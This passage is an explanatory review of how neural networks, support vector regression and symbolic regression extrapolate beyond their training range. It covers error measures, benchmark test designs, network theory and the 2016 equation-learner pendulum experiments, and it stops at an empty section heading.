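# Neural networks and symbolic models outside their training range: what benchmark comparisons show about generalisation

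## Testing a model outside its training range

Regression is the task of predicting a number from other numbers. A regression model is a function fitted to examples, each of which pairs input values with an output, and it gives an output for any input. To model a robot arm, an engineer could record its joint angles and the position of its hand, then fit a function that predicts the position from the angles. The examples cover only a limited region of input values, called the training range. For the arm, this might be all joint angles between −90 and 90 degrees.

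Interpolation is prediction for new inputs inside the training range, and extrapolation is prediction for inputs outside it. Martius and Lampert (2016), in *Extrapolation and learning equations*, use a robot arm to explain why the difference matters. Someone may run the arm outside its specifications for a time, at wider angles or higher speeds than any in the training examples, and the model should still predict well, or at least not fail catastrophically. Martius and Lampert regard interpolation from dense data as a solved problem, at least in concept. Extrapolation is much harder, and models that interpolate equally well can differ greatly in how well they extrapolate.

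Some regression methods fit a flexible curve that people can't usefully interpret, while others return an explicit formula. If that formula is the true law, it also holds outside the training range, so researchers hope that formula-finding methods extrapolate better.

### The models

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a feed-forward neural network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds constants, and passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function called the activation. Common activations are tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each lowering the squared error on the training examples. With enough units, an MLP can closely approximate any continuous function on a bounded region.

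Support vector regression (SVR) builds its prediction out of bumps. In its most common version, with a radial basis function kernel, the prediction is

f(x) = b + Σ wᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²),

a constant b plus a bell-shaped bump around each of a selection of training points xᵢ. The weight wᵢ sets the height of a bump and γ its width. Training ignores errors below a tolerance ε, and a further setting, C, fixes how heavily larger errors count against the smoothness of the curve. The user has to choose γ, ε and C, usually by trying out a grid of values.

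*Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) describes symbolic regression as finding an explicit formula as well as fitting its constants, whereas ordinary curve fitting only adjusts the constants of a given formula. Researchers call a formula whose constants have not yet been set, such as cos(ax + b), a skeleton. A standard numerical optimiser can then fit a and b.

Search-based symbolic regression starts from scratch on each dataset. Most programs use genetic programming: they keep a population of candidate formulas, score each one on the training data, and create the next generation by altering the better ones and swapping pieces between them. PySR, an open-source program that appears repeatedly in recent comparisons, alternates this evolution with simplifying the candidates and fitting their constants. Other programs enumerate short formulas. Enumeration finds the true formula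 if it is short enough, but the number of candidates grows at least exponentially with the number of operators (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026, *ERBench*).

Pre-trained symbolic regression does most of its computation before it receives the dataset to be fitted. In *End-to-end symbolic regression with transformers*, Kamienny, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2022) generated random formulas, evaluated each at up to 200 random input points, and trained a transformer (the type of network behind language models) to produce the formula from the points. Training took about 50 rounds of 3 million examples. Given a new dataset, the trained transformer generates a formula symbol by symbol, including constants, which an optimiser then refines. This takes far less time than a search. The pre-training domain is the set of input values used to evaluate the artificial formulas, and for some systems it is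 a hard limit. For example, the sampling range of *SymFormer* (2022), a transformer trained on hundreds of millions of formulas, cannot be changed after training. Kamienny and colleagues avoid this limit by rescaling every dataset to mean 0 and variance 1 before giving it to the transformer, then undoing the rescaling in the formula.

Some methods combine neural networks with symbolic models. *Synthesizing Physics Formulae with Transformers* (Wang, Bulitko and colleagues, 2026) lists a family of methods that use a general-purpose language model to propose candidate formulas. Martius and Lampert's equation learner (EQL) is a small neural network whose units are operations such as sine and multiplication. Training drives most of its weights to zero, and the remaining network can be read as a formula.

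### Measures of error

Suppose the true outputs at four test points are 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a model predicts 1, 3, 5 and 9. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, here √((0 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4) = 1. RMSE has the same units as the output, so for the robot arm it might be one centimetre. Whether that is good depends on how much the output varies.

R² builds that comparison in. It is one minus the squared error divided by the squared spread of the true values around their mean:

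R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is a true value, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the mean of the true values. In the example the mean is 4, the spread is 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20, and R² is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. A perfect model scores 1, and one that predicts 4 every time scores 0. There is no lower limit. A model that gets the order backwards and predicts 7, 5, 3 and 1 has a squared error of 80 and an R² of −3.

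R² measures a model's squared error relative to the spread of the true values at the test points, so the same error can look small or large depending on the region tested. If the true values were 10, 30, 50 and 70, an error of 2 on one of them would leave R² at 0.998. When a function grows steeply outside the training range, R² can therefore stay high despite sizeable errors. Kahlmeyer and colleagues give the example of x² and x² + log x. At x = 100 the two differ by 4.6 in about 10,000, so slightly noisy data cannot separate them there, though the logarithm may matter to a scientist.

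For that reason they prefer to ask whether a method finds the true formula. The recovery rate is the share of test problems on which it does. Success usually includes formulas that differ from the truth by an added constant or a constant factor. If the truth is x² + x, then 2x² + 2x counts but x² + 1.01x does not. No procedure can decide in every case whether two formulas are equivalent, so Kahlmeyer and colleagues compared a computer algebra check, which can miss a match, with a numerical check at 1,000 random points, and found no difference. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the same criterion in *UniSymNet* and assume that a recovered formula extrapolates perfectly. This is true only if the constants are also right, since x² + x + 3 counts as a recovery of x² + x but is 3 too high everywhere.

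Most comparisons cover many problems and report one number. Because R² has no lower limit, one very low score can dominate a plain average. Suppose method A scores 1 on nine problems and −1,000 on a tenth, while method B scores 0.85 on all ten. The plain averages are −99.1 for A and 0.85 for B. If failures count as 0, A averages 0.9 and ranks above B. If the measure is the share of problems with R² of at least 0.99, A scores 90% and B scores 0%.

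Papers summarise R² scores in different ways. Kamienny and colleagues set R² to 0 for pathological cases, which made up less than 1% of their interpolation tests. Wang and colleagues report the share of problems with R² at or above 0.99, while *ParFam* (2023) uses a stricter cut-off of 0.999. Aldeia and colleagues plot the share of runs that reach each possible threshold. The area under their curve between 0 and 1 equals the average R² with every negative value set to 0, so it treats slightly negative and extremely negative scores the same. The choice of summary matters most in extrapolation, where extreme failures are normal.

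### Ways of building the test

The usual way to test a regression model is to hold back a random part of the data, typically a quarter, as Aldeia and colleagues do in their benchmark. The held-back points come from the same region as the rest, so this measures interpolation. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines extrapolation error as the expected error over inputs drawn only from outside the region that the training data cover. The definition doesn't specify how to draw those inputs, and researchers have done it in quite different ways.

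One common design tests on a wider range that contains the training range. Li and colleagues train on an interval [a, b] and test on [a − c, b + c], which is twice as long. *MetaSymNet* (2023) and *A Neural-Guided Dynamic Symbolic Network for Exploring Mathematical Expressions from Data* (2023) both train on points between −2 and 2 and test on a range from −5 to 5. Some of the test is therefore still interpolation, and the proportion depends on the number of inputs.

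If a model has d inputs and its training range is a box with each input between −h and h, the box has volume (2h)^d. Doubling every side gives a box of volume (4h)^d, which is 2^d times as large. The region of the larger box outside the training range is therefore 2^d − 1 times the size of the training range, and a point drawn uniformly at random from the larger box has a 1/2^d chance of falling inside the training range.

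| Inputs (d) | Outer region, in training ranges | Share of the doubled box inside the training range | Share of the outer region where every input is out of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 25% | 33% |
| 4 | 15 | 6.25% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Li and colleagues test extrapolation on problems with one or two inputs, so a quarter to a half of the test points lie where the model had training data, unless the function's domain cuts the interval short. In the −5 to 5 design, the share is 40% with one input. These points lower the overall error of a model that fails outside the training range, but by less than their share of the test set. If the model's error inside the range is negligible, doubling the range of a single input gives an overall RMSE that is 71% of the RMSE in the outer region alone. With four inputs, each with its range doubled, the figure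 is 97%.

Martius and Lampert train on the box from −h to h and test on two regions outside it, a near one that reaches to 1.5h and a far one that reaches to 2h. Both regions start at the edge of the training range, so the far region contains the near one. With two inputs, the near region is 1.25 times the size of the training range and the far region is 3 times its size, and about 42% of the far test points are also near points. A far score therefore averages over all distances out to 2h, and over points with different numbers of inputs out of range. With four inputs, only one far point in fifteen has all four out of range, as the last column of the table shows.

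Wang and colleagues instead shift each input's whole range upwards by k times its training width, for k from 1 to 128, without changing the width. An input that ran from 1 to 5 in training runs from 513 to 517 at k = 128. All the inputs leave their training ranges together, and the test goes much further out than one that doubles the range. Some formulas are undefined that far out. In those cases Wang and colleagues stop each input at the last value that works, so the actual shift can be smaller than k times the training width.

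Another way to test a model outside its training range is to stretch the test inputs around their centre. Kamienny and colleagues rescale the test points to spreads of up to 32, compared with a spread of 1 for the training points, and *Transformer-based Planning for Symbolic Regression* (2023) uses the same method with scales from 1 to 16. Because the centre stays in place, some test points can still fall inside the training range. A single normally distributed input, stretched sixteenfold, would fall within two training standard deviations of the centre about 10% of the time.

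All these designs need the true formula, because the tester has to compute correct outputs at arbitrary points. With measured data, the tester can only hold out a group of measurements. Martius and Lampert did this with the X-ray energies of chemical elements, training on atomic numbers 10 to 91 and testing on 92 to 100, which extends the range by about a ninth of its width. For a real double pendulum, they trained on one short recorded swing and tested on another in which both segments make full rotations. Such tests are closer to what a user would face, but the available data limit how far outside the training range they can go, and a held-out group may partly overlap that range. The second pendulum swing, for example, covers a much larger region than the first and may pass through it.

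### Why the data do not settle the answer

Suppose a smooth function f fits every training example between −2 and 2. Define h(x) as 0 for x up to 2 and as c·e^(−1/(x − 2)) beyond that. Then f + h equals f on the training range and is smooth at x = 2. At x = 3 it differs from f by about 0.37c, and c can be any number, so f + h can take any value there. Infinitely many smooth functions therefore agree on the training range but differ outside it, and more data from that range would not rule out any of them.

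Martius and Lampert assume that the true function is an analytic expression, as physics formulas usually are. Two analytic functions that agree on a whole interval agree everywhere, so in principle behaviour in one region fixes behaviour in the rest. In practice, a dataset has only finitely many noisy points. Martius and Lampert compare cos(x) with the first terms of its power series, 1 − x²/2 + x⁴/24. Between −1 and 1 the two never differ by more than 0.0014, which measurement noise of 0.01 would hide unless there were very many points. At x = 2 the gap is 0.08. At x = 6 the cosine is 0.96 and the polynomial is 37. They choose the cosine by Occam's razor, preferring the simpler of two formulas that explain the data. This rule is sensible, but it is an assumption about the world that the data between −1 and 1 cannot confirm.

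Sometimes the assumption comes from knowledge of the subject. Kahlmeyer and colleagues consider a cooling object, whose temperature approaches room temperature exponentially under Newton's law. They fit polynomials to the first 35 minutes of readings and choose one using a standard criterion that penalises extra terms. The chosen polynomial fits those readings closely but later falls below room temperature. A physicist would reject it using knowledge of cooling that the readings don't contain.

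Every model in the comparisons comes with an assumption about how the function continues outside the training range, whether or not its user chose it. Xu and colleagues argue that training by gradient descent limits what an MLP does there, despite its flexibility, so the activation and the training procedure together determine how the curve continues. For SVR, the assumption lies in the kernel. Its bumps fade with distance, so Martius and Lampert left such units out of their own network as having no prospect of extrapolating. Symbolic regression relies on the true function being a fairly short formula made of the operators on its list. Pre-trained symbolic regression also relies on the new dataset resembling the artificial ones, both in its formula and, unless rescaling takes care of it, in its input values.

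## One cubic curve continued by different models

Suppose several models have each learned the curve y = x³ + x² + x perfectly between x = −1 and x = 1. The curve has height 3 and slope 6 at x = 1, and height −1 and slope 2 at x = −1. The models would all get the same score on a test inside the training range, and would differ only in how they continue the curve outside it.

Outside the training range, a network of ReLU units continues in a straight line. In the simplest version, it follows the tangents at the edges, 6x − 3 on the right and 2x + 1 on the left. A network of tanh units, or of sigmoid units (the same S-shape running from 0 to 1), flattens out. In the simplest version, it stays at the edge values, 3 on the right and −1 on the left. SVR returns to the constant b in its formula. Here we take b to be 1/3, the average height of the curve over the training range, and assume that the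 model moves to it at once. A symbolic model that has found x³ + x² + x is correct everywhere.

| Continuation outside [−1, 1] | Prediction at x = 2 (truth 14) | Prediction at x = 4 (truth 84) | R² on [−1.5, 1.5] | R² on [−2, 2] | R² on [−4, 4] | R² on [−10, 10] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent lines (ReLU) | 9 | 21 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Edge values (tanh, sigmoid) | 3 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
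| Constant 1/3 (SVR) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.10 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Correct formula | 14 | 84 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These scores assume test points spread evenly over the whole interval, including the training range. The tangent row can be checked by subtracting each line from the curve, which gives an error of (x − 1)²(x + 3) on the right and (x + 1)²(x − 1) on the left. Over [−2, 2], the squared error integrates to 6.3 and the curve's squared deviation from its mean integrates to 73.2, so R² is 1 − 6.3/73.2 = 0.91. Over [−4, 4], the two integrals are 3,055 and 5,725, so R² is 0.47.

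The models are the same in every column, but the straight lines look nearly perfect on [−1.5, 1.5] and poor on [−4, 4]. Here, a model's score depends much more on the width of the test region than on whether that region includes the training range. When the training range is excluded, the tangent lines still score 0.91 out to 2 and drop only to 0.46 out to 4, while the edge values drop from 0.50 to 0.45 out to 2.

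On [−10, 10] the R² scores cluster near 0. At x = 10 the curve has reached 1,110 and the tangent line 57. Both flat models are about as far off as a horizontal line at the mean would be, so their R² scores are nearly the same. When a curve grows this fast, the R² of a model that grows much more slowly approaches 0 and stays there, however large its errors become.

Continuing along the tangent beats holding the edge value on the cubic, but does much worse on a bounded curve such as sin x. Suppose the models learn sin x perfectly between −π and π and are tested from π to 3π. The tangent at π keeps falling while the sine oscillates, which gives an R² of about −30. Holding the edge value, 0, gives an R² of exactly 0. A benchmark's choice of functions can therefore determine which kind of network looks better.

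The four rows of the table are idealised. A trained model fits its data imperfectly and does not switch to its final behaviour exactly at the edge of the training range.

### A formula that is nearly right

The table gives symbolic regression a perfect score because it assumes the method finds the correct formula. The polynomial 1 − x²/2 + x⁴/24, which Martius and Lampert compare with cos x, shows what can happen when the formula is wrong. Its error is 0.001 at x = 1 and 0.08 at x = 2, but at x = 4 it gives 3.67 where the cosine is −0.65, an error of 4.3. Its R² is 0.997 on [−2, 2] and −1.9 on [−4, 4]. A model that learned the cosine perfectly on [−1, 1] and continued it along tangent lines would score 0.73 on [−4, 4], and one that kept the edge value constant outside [−1, 1] would score −0.96. The polynomial scores worst of the three because its x⁴ term dominates when x is far from zero.

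Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* on a similar pair of functions, sin x and the terms of its power series up to x⁹, which agree to within about 1% between −π and π. They fitted noiseless sine data from that range with SINDy, a method that builds a formula by choosing a few terms from a fixed list. With plain x as its input, SINDy's average absolute error was 0.0% of the average absolute true value inside the training range and more than 9,999% between π and 3π. When the data came from the polynomial instead, the error was 0.0% in both ranges.

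They also prove a limit on how well any procedure can choose between two such functions. Suppose a dataset has n points with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, and the two functions differ by ε in root mean square over the training range. For at least one of the two, the chance of choosing correctly is then at most Φ(√n ε / 2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This limit applies to cross-validation and every other test that uses only data from the training range. For the cosine and its quartic on [−1, 1], ε is 0.00038. With 1,000 points and noise of 0.01, the limit is 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. With 10,000 points it rises to 97%. But a single reading at x = 2, where the two functions differ by eight times the noise, would almost certainly identify the right one.

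A formula can also have the right structure but slightly wrong constants, and the size of the resulting error depends on which constant is wrong. If a method returns 1.01x³ + x² + x for the cubic, the error at x = 4 is 0.64 out of 84, and R² on [−4, 4] is 0.9999. If it returns sin(1.01x) for sin x, the phase error grows with x, and by x ≈ 314 the two waves are half a cycle apart.

### Why ReLU networks go straight

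A ReLU unit computes max(0, wx + b), whose graph is straight except for one kink at x = −b/w. A sum of such units is therefore straight between neighbouring kinks and beyond the last one. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, prove more generally that the output of a ReLU network of any depth, with any number of inputs, approaches a straight line along any direction as the distance grows.

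We can infer little from that result about what happens at x = 2. A network can fit the cubic closely on [−1, 1] and still have a kink at x = 3, or at x = 3,000. Xu and colleagues go further by taking training into account. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer trained by gradient descent on the squared error. It applies in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the network is infinitely wide, its random starting weights have a particular scale, and each training step is infinitely small.

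The theorem concerns the slope of the output along a direction v, measured from a point at distance t from the origin to a point slightly further out. This slope approaches a constant β as t grows. The rate is O(1/t), so a distance of order 1/ε is enough to bring the slope within ε of β. The constants in this rate depend on the training data and the direction, so the theorem does not determine how far out the network becomes straight on a given problem. It also does not guarantee that β equals the slope at the edge of the training range.

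The evidence for both points is experimental. Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the predictions of trained networks outside the training range, and the R² was always above 0.99 across various network depths, widths and training settings. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on a sine, a straight line and a quadratic. The networks generally continued the local trend near the edge of the data.

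The local trend is close to the tangent but usually not equal to it. A ReLU network's fit ends in a straight piece at the edge of the training range, and the network extends the slope of that piece. Suppose the last piece on the cubic ran from x = 0.8 to x = 1 and met the curve at both ends. Its slope would be 5.24 instead of 6, and the prediction at x = 4 would be 18.7 instead of 21. More data helps the network place its kinks inside the range, but the prediction outside the range is still a straight line. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted x² on [−3, 3] with 12 hidden units and raised the number of training points from 5 to 150. The number of kinks in use rose only from 10 to 12, while the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052.

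Smooth relatives of ReLU behave in much the same way. GELU, a common activation in transformers, is nearly 0 for large negative inputs and nearly equal to its input for large positive ones. Rocha and colleagues trained a GELU network with 64 hidden units on x² over [−3, 3] and found that it grew on both sides of that range. The 34 units with positive input weights produced the growth on the right, and the 30 with negative input weights produced the growth on the left. The network's final slopes were 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, close to the slopes of x² at the edges of the training range, 6 and −6. At x = 200 the network's output was 1,100, while x² is 40,000. Of 15 such networks of various widths, 14 grew on both sides.

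A straight-line continuation is correct when the true function is straight outside the training range. Xu and colleagues prove that a ReLU network in the same regime learns a linear function everywhere if it has enough training data and the data cover every direction from the origin. Data filling a box around the origin meet this second condition. In principle, as few as 2d examples are enough for d inputs, with one on each side of the origin along d perpendicular directions.

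Linear regression doesn't need data in every direction, because it can only fit a plane. The function fitted by a ReLU network can bend, so data in one direction do not fix its slope in another. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, errors on linear functions were small when the data covered all directions, and much larger when some inputs were always negative or one input never varied. The networks failed on quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. With suitable settings they succeeded on the sum of absolute values |x₁| + … + |x_d|, which is straight along every ray from the origin, although it isn't linear overall.

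Rocha and colleagues add that the training data must cover every bend in the function. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth curve with fifty teeth exactly, but if its training data cover only three teeth, it won't produce the other forty-seven. No amount of data from [−1, 1] would make the network's straight-line continuation of the cubic correct, because the cubic never becomes straight.

### Why tanh and sigmoid networks flatten

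Ziyin and colleagues also prove that the output of any tanh network approaches a constant along every direction. *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) shows that, for networks with one input and one output, the distance between the output and its final constant is at most Ce^(−κ(x − 1)) to the right of x = 1, for some positive C and κ. The difference between tanh z and its limit of 1 or −1 is at most 2e^(−2|z|). A first-layer unit computes tanh(wx + b), so unless w is 0 it approaches its limit exponentially fast as x grows. The second layer then receives inputs that approach constants, so its outputs do too, and so on up to the network's output. The same argument applies to sigmoid networks.

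Both constants depend on the weights, and so does how soon the network levels off. A unit computing tanh(x) is within 0.005 of its limit at x = 3, whereas one computing tanh(0.2x) gets that close only at x = 15. Dakhmouche and Gorji say in their informal summary that the network converges to a constant as it approaches the border of the training range, but their proof concerns large distances and does not establish how soon the flattening begins. The sigmoid network that Rocha and colleagues fitted to x² on [−3, 3] kept rising past the edges, where x² is 9, and levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A real tanh network trained on the cubic would probably also overshoot its edge values, and so score better than the table's 0.50 on [−2, 2].

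Dakhmouche and Gorji attribute the problem to a lack of variety in a network's building blocks. They tested a small change, replacing a standard sigmoid network with a weighted sum of subnetworks of different depths, and compared the mean squared errors outside the training range.

| True function | Standard network | Sum of subnetworks |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 1.172 | 0.082 |
| Complex periodic function | 1.592 | 0.416 |
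| Quadratic | 0.218 | 0.149 |
| Tanh | 0.0018 | 0.0076 |

The error on the sine fell by a factor of 14. The standard network had done badly, since answering 0 everywhere gives an error of only 0.5 over whole cycles. On tanh the change made the error four times as large, though the error was still small. The standard network already had a flat continuation, which is right for tanh.

The theorem also applies to the modified network, because a weighted sum of sigmoid networks flattens whenever its parts do. Any gain must come from the range before it flattens. The results on electricity data are consistent with this. Averaged over three runs, the modified network had an error of 11.5 against 15.0 on the shortest test window, but 12.0 against 12.2 on the longest, which was four times as wide.

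### SVR and other kernel models

The behaviour of SVR follows from its formula, the constant b plus a weighted bump around each of a selection of training points. All the training points lie in [−1, 1], so at x = 1 + d each of them is at least d away. The bump with weight wᵢ then adds or subtracts at most |wᵢ|e^(−γd²), and

|f(x) − b| ≤ (Σ|wᵢ|) · e^(−γd²).

As d grows, the right-hand side goes to 0, so f(x) returns to b. Numata and Tanaka (2020) likewise note in *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* that predictions of the properties of new chemical compounds converge to the constant whatever the trend of the data. They also say the predictions converge to the mean of the training outputs, which is only roughly right, because training sets b to make the curve fit the data and b need not equal the mean.

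How quickly an SVR's prediction returns to b outside the training range depends on γ and on the weights. Suppose the absolute weights add up to 1,000. With γ = 1, the bound guarantees that the prediction is within 1 of b from about d = 2.6 onwards. With γ = 0.1, which makes the bumps wider, the guarantee starts only at about d = 8.3. An SVR with wide bumps can therefore follow the cubic for some way past the edge, and the table's instant drop to 1/3 is the extreme case. Choosing γ from a grid therefore also affects how far the model will follow a trend.

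The prediction of an infinitely wide network, averaged over its random starting weights, is also a weighted sum of kernel values, one for each training point, as Ziomek and colleagues explain. In SVR the kernel fades to 0 with distance, so only the constant remains far from the training points. The kernel of a ReLU network grows as the input grows, which produces the straight line.

Ziomek and colleagues show that a small change to the network, adding Layer Norm, makes its kernel bounded. Layer Norm is a common operation that subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so making the input ten times larger no longer makes the later layers' values ten times larger. They prove that an infinitely wide network with at least one Layer Norm has a bounded average output for any training set, and that without one there are training sets for which the output grows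 without limit. In their experiments on the sine, the line and the quadratic, the outputs of the networks with Layer Norm quickly levelled off.

They also tried this on real data, training on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and testing on larger ones. On the larger proteins, the networks with Layer Norm had an R² of 0.50, against 0.31 for the standard network. On held-out smaller proteins, the scores were about 0.60 and 0.58 respectively. Ziomek and colleagues note that a bounded prediction need not be correct. On the cubic, Layer Norm would replace the straight line with something closer to the flat predictions in the table, and lower the score.

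### Networks with very many inputs

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, report behaviour that seems to contradict the straight-line result. They studied image and text networks on 8 datasets and made the inputs progressively less like the training data, for example by adding noise to images or rotating them. The predictions moved towards a constant close to the best single answer that doesn't depend on the input. For a network trained on squared error, that answer is the mean of the training outputs, which is the 1/3 in the table's third row.

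Kang and colleagues attribute this to the trained network's weights, which respond strongly only to the few directions along which the training data vary. An unfamiliar image lies mostly outside those directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. By the last layers, little is left except the constants that each layer adds, and their combined effect is close to the best single answer the network could give for every input. The researchers also found exceptions, such as inputs designed to fool the network, and say they cannot yet predict when the pattern will hold.

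The two results describe different ways of leaving the training data. Xu and colleagues move outwards along a fixed ray, so the input keeps getting larger. A noisy or rotated photograph isn't much larger than a clean one, but its input vector points in a different direction. Both effects can occur in the same network. Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis uses ReLU networks without added constants in the hidden layers, so doubling the input exactly doubles the output. But the analysis covers only inputs of length at most 1, so it doesn't address what happens as inputs keep growing along a ray.

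Architecture also affects extrapolation. Rocha and colleagues point out that many image and text networks contain normalisation layers, which limit their internal values, and that classifiers output probabilities, which are bounded. Ziomek and colleagues add that with very many inputs, the kernel of a plain ReLU network is nearly constant for inputs of moderate size. None of this helps a plain network with one input and an unrestricted output. On the cubic, such a network can extrapolate in only two directions, left and right, and the training data cover both.

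### Units that resemble the curve

If the activation function determines how a network extrapolates, one that resembles the true function should help. Xu and colleagues tested tanh, cosine and quadratic activations on tanh, cosine and quadratic functions, and the networks extrapolated well when the two matched. However, a tanh network extrapolated tanh only when the training range was wide enough, and they tested cosine networks on at most two inputs because cosine units were hard to train. Networks of squaring units extrapolated a quadratic with two layers of weights but not with four, because each extra hidden layer doubles the highest power the network can produce. To represent the cubic, such a network needs two hidden layers, which also allow an x⁴ term. Unless training makes that term exactly 0, it dominates far from the data, as in the polynomial that approximates the cosine.

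*Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025), a survey of networks that multiply the outputs of their layers together, includes a theorem that these networks similarly continue as polynomials of at most a fixed degree outside the training range. The survey notes that knowing the degree is not enough to extrapolate correctly, because the coefficients must also be right.

Most of the work on matching activations concerns periodic functions. Ziyin and colleagues proposed an activation called Snake, x + sin²(ax)/a, which rises overall with a ripple whose frequency depends on a. In their test, a network with a = 10 learned a sine and continued it with the correct frequency and a slightly wrong height. They also prove that a wide enough Snake network can come as close as desired to any continuous periodic function, over all x, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find suitable weights.

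In *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022) found that Snake and other periodic activations consistently failed to continue periodic signals, whether or not training could adjust the frequency parameter a. Training often raised the frequency until the ripples could pass through the training points, and missed the true period. In the simplest test, a single Snake unit with a starting between 0.7 and 1.3 was trained on a signal generated by a Snake unit with a = 1. Only a small minority of runs reached a = 1. Most of the others stopped at a nearby value where any small change made the fit worse.

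In *FAN*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) report that networks whose layers combine sine and cosine units with ordinary ones continued periodic functions of one input outside the training range, while MLPs and transformers failed to. Their test data covered both the training range and the region outside it, but the plots show the two separately. *How Does Fourier Analysis Network Work?* (2025) disputes the reason for these gains. It finds that the cosine units tend to make results worse, and that the sine units help because the sine has a non-zero slope at 0, which eases training, not because it is periodic.

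Someone who already knows the period can avoid this difficulty by changing the inputs. Aguilar and colleagues trained the same tanh network twice on a sine between −π and π, once with x as the input and once with sin x and cos x. The error inside the training range was 0.3% both times. Between π and 3π it was 155.9% with x and 0.3% with sin x and cos x. Every x beyond the range has the same sine and cosine as some x inside it, so the second network only had to interpolate.

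To find an unknown period, Belcak and Wattenhofer trained populations of small networks, each with its own guess at the period, and fed each network the remainder of x after division by its guess. They took the next generation's guesses from the networks that best predicted held-out points from the training range. These populations extrapolated better than recurrent networks, which process a signal step by step, and recurrent networks did better than the networks with periodic activations.

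## The pendulum experiments of 2016: an equation learner against MLP and SVR

Sine units can continue a sine curve, but someone has to know beforehand that the curve is periodic, and training often settles on the wrong frequency. Martius and Lampert instead put several kinds of unit into one network and let training remove the unnecessary ones. They tested this equation learner (EQL) against an MLP and SVR on a simulated pendulum, then on harder problems. The EQL clearly outperformed both on most of them, but had little or no advantage on three.

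### How the equation learner works

Like an MLP, the EQL starts each layer with weighted sums of the inputs y plus constants, z = Wy + b. An MLP then applies the same activation function to every entry of z, whereas the EQL sends different entries to different units. Identity units pass an entry on unchanged, others compute its sine, cosine or sigmoid, and product units multiply two entries. The last layer only computes weighted sums of its inputs.

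For the pendulum, the network's inputs are the angle x₁ and the angular velocity x₂. Its outputs are their rates of change, x₂ and −9.81 sin x₁, both divided by 9.81 to bring them to a similar size. The network needs one identity unit that receives x₂ and one sine unit that receives −x₁. If all other weights are zero, the remaining connections give the two formulas directly.

Product units take only two factors, so each hidden layer at most doubles the highest power in the formula. Martius and Lampert avoided products of many factors because they behave like high-order polynomials, which are rare in physics and overfit easily. Identity units let a deep network express a shallow formula. The network had no units for square roots, logarithms or division, which are undefined or infinite for some inputs.

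Training lowers the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This penalty pushes weights towards zero, and a weight of exactly zero removes a connection from the formula. Martius and Lampert switch the penalty on and off in three phases:

1. For the first quarter of training, λ is 0, so the weights can move freely to reasonable starting values. With the penalty on from the beginning, weights rarely change sign, and many reach zero and stay there.
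2. Until 95% of the way through, λ is positive, and many weights shrink almost to zero.
3. For the last 5%, λ is 0 again, but every weight smaller than 0.001 stays fixed at zero. The other weights adjust to the data.

The last phase corrects a bias in the constants. For a model with a single weight w and best fit w₀, a penalty λ|w| moves the optimum to w₀ − λ/(2s), where s is the mean squared input. The resulting error may be tiny inside the training range, but it grows with distance if the weight is the frequency of a sine.

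### The pendulum test

Martius and Lampert drew 1,000 training points uniformly from the square in which both inputs lie between −2 and 2, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the outputs. This range covers 64% of a sine period, including a peak and a trough. They tested on 1,000 new points from the square, 1,000 from the near outer region, extending to ±3, and 1,000 from the far outer region, extending to ±4.

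All three methods were tuned. The EQL had one hidden layer with one, three or five units of each type and nine possible values of the penalty strength λ, for 27 settings. The MLP had one or two hidden layers of 5, 10 or 20 tanh units and the same nine values of λ, for 54 settings. For SVR there were 160 combinations of C, ε and γ. Martius and Lampert chose the final models using held-out data from inside the training range, and for the EQL they also favoured networks with few active units.

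| RMSE on the pendulum | Inside | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQL | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| MLP | 0.014 | 0.150 | 0.364 |
| SVR | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.18 |

The figures for the EQL and the MLP are averages over ten random starts. Inside the training range, all three methods had errors close to the noise level. In the far region, the MLP's error was 23 times the EQL's, and SVR's was 11 times the EQL's.

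Martius and Lampert overstate how badly SVR does in the far region when they write that it fails catastrophically. Always predicting 0 there would give an RMSE of about 0.48. Relative to that baseline, SVR has an R² of about 0.86, the MLP about 0.42 and the EQL 0.999. The region is also milder than its name suggests, because for a third of its points only the velocity is outside its training range.

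One of the trained EQLs reduced to 0.103x₂ and sin(−x₁). The correct constant in the first formula is 1/9.81, or 0.102. At x₂ = 4 the difference changes the output by 0.004, which is less than the noise. So the network found the law, but under favourable conditions. Its units included sine, the law contained a single sine, and the data covered more than half of a period. The MLP had only tanh units, which level off, and none of its settings could have changed that.

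### Robot arms and longer formulas

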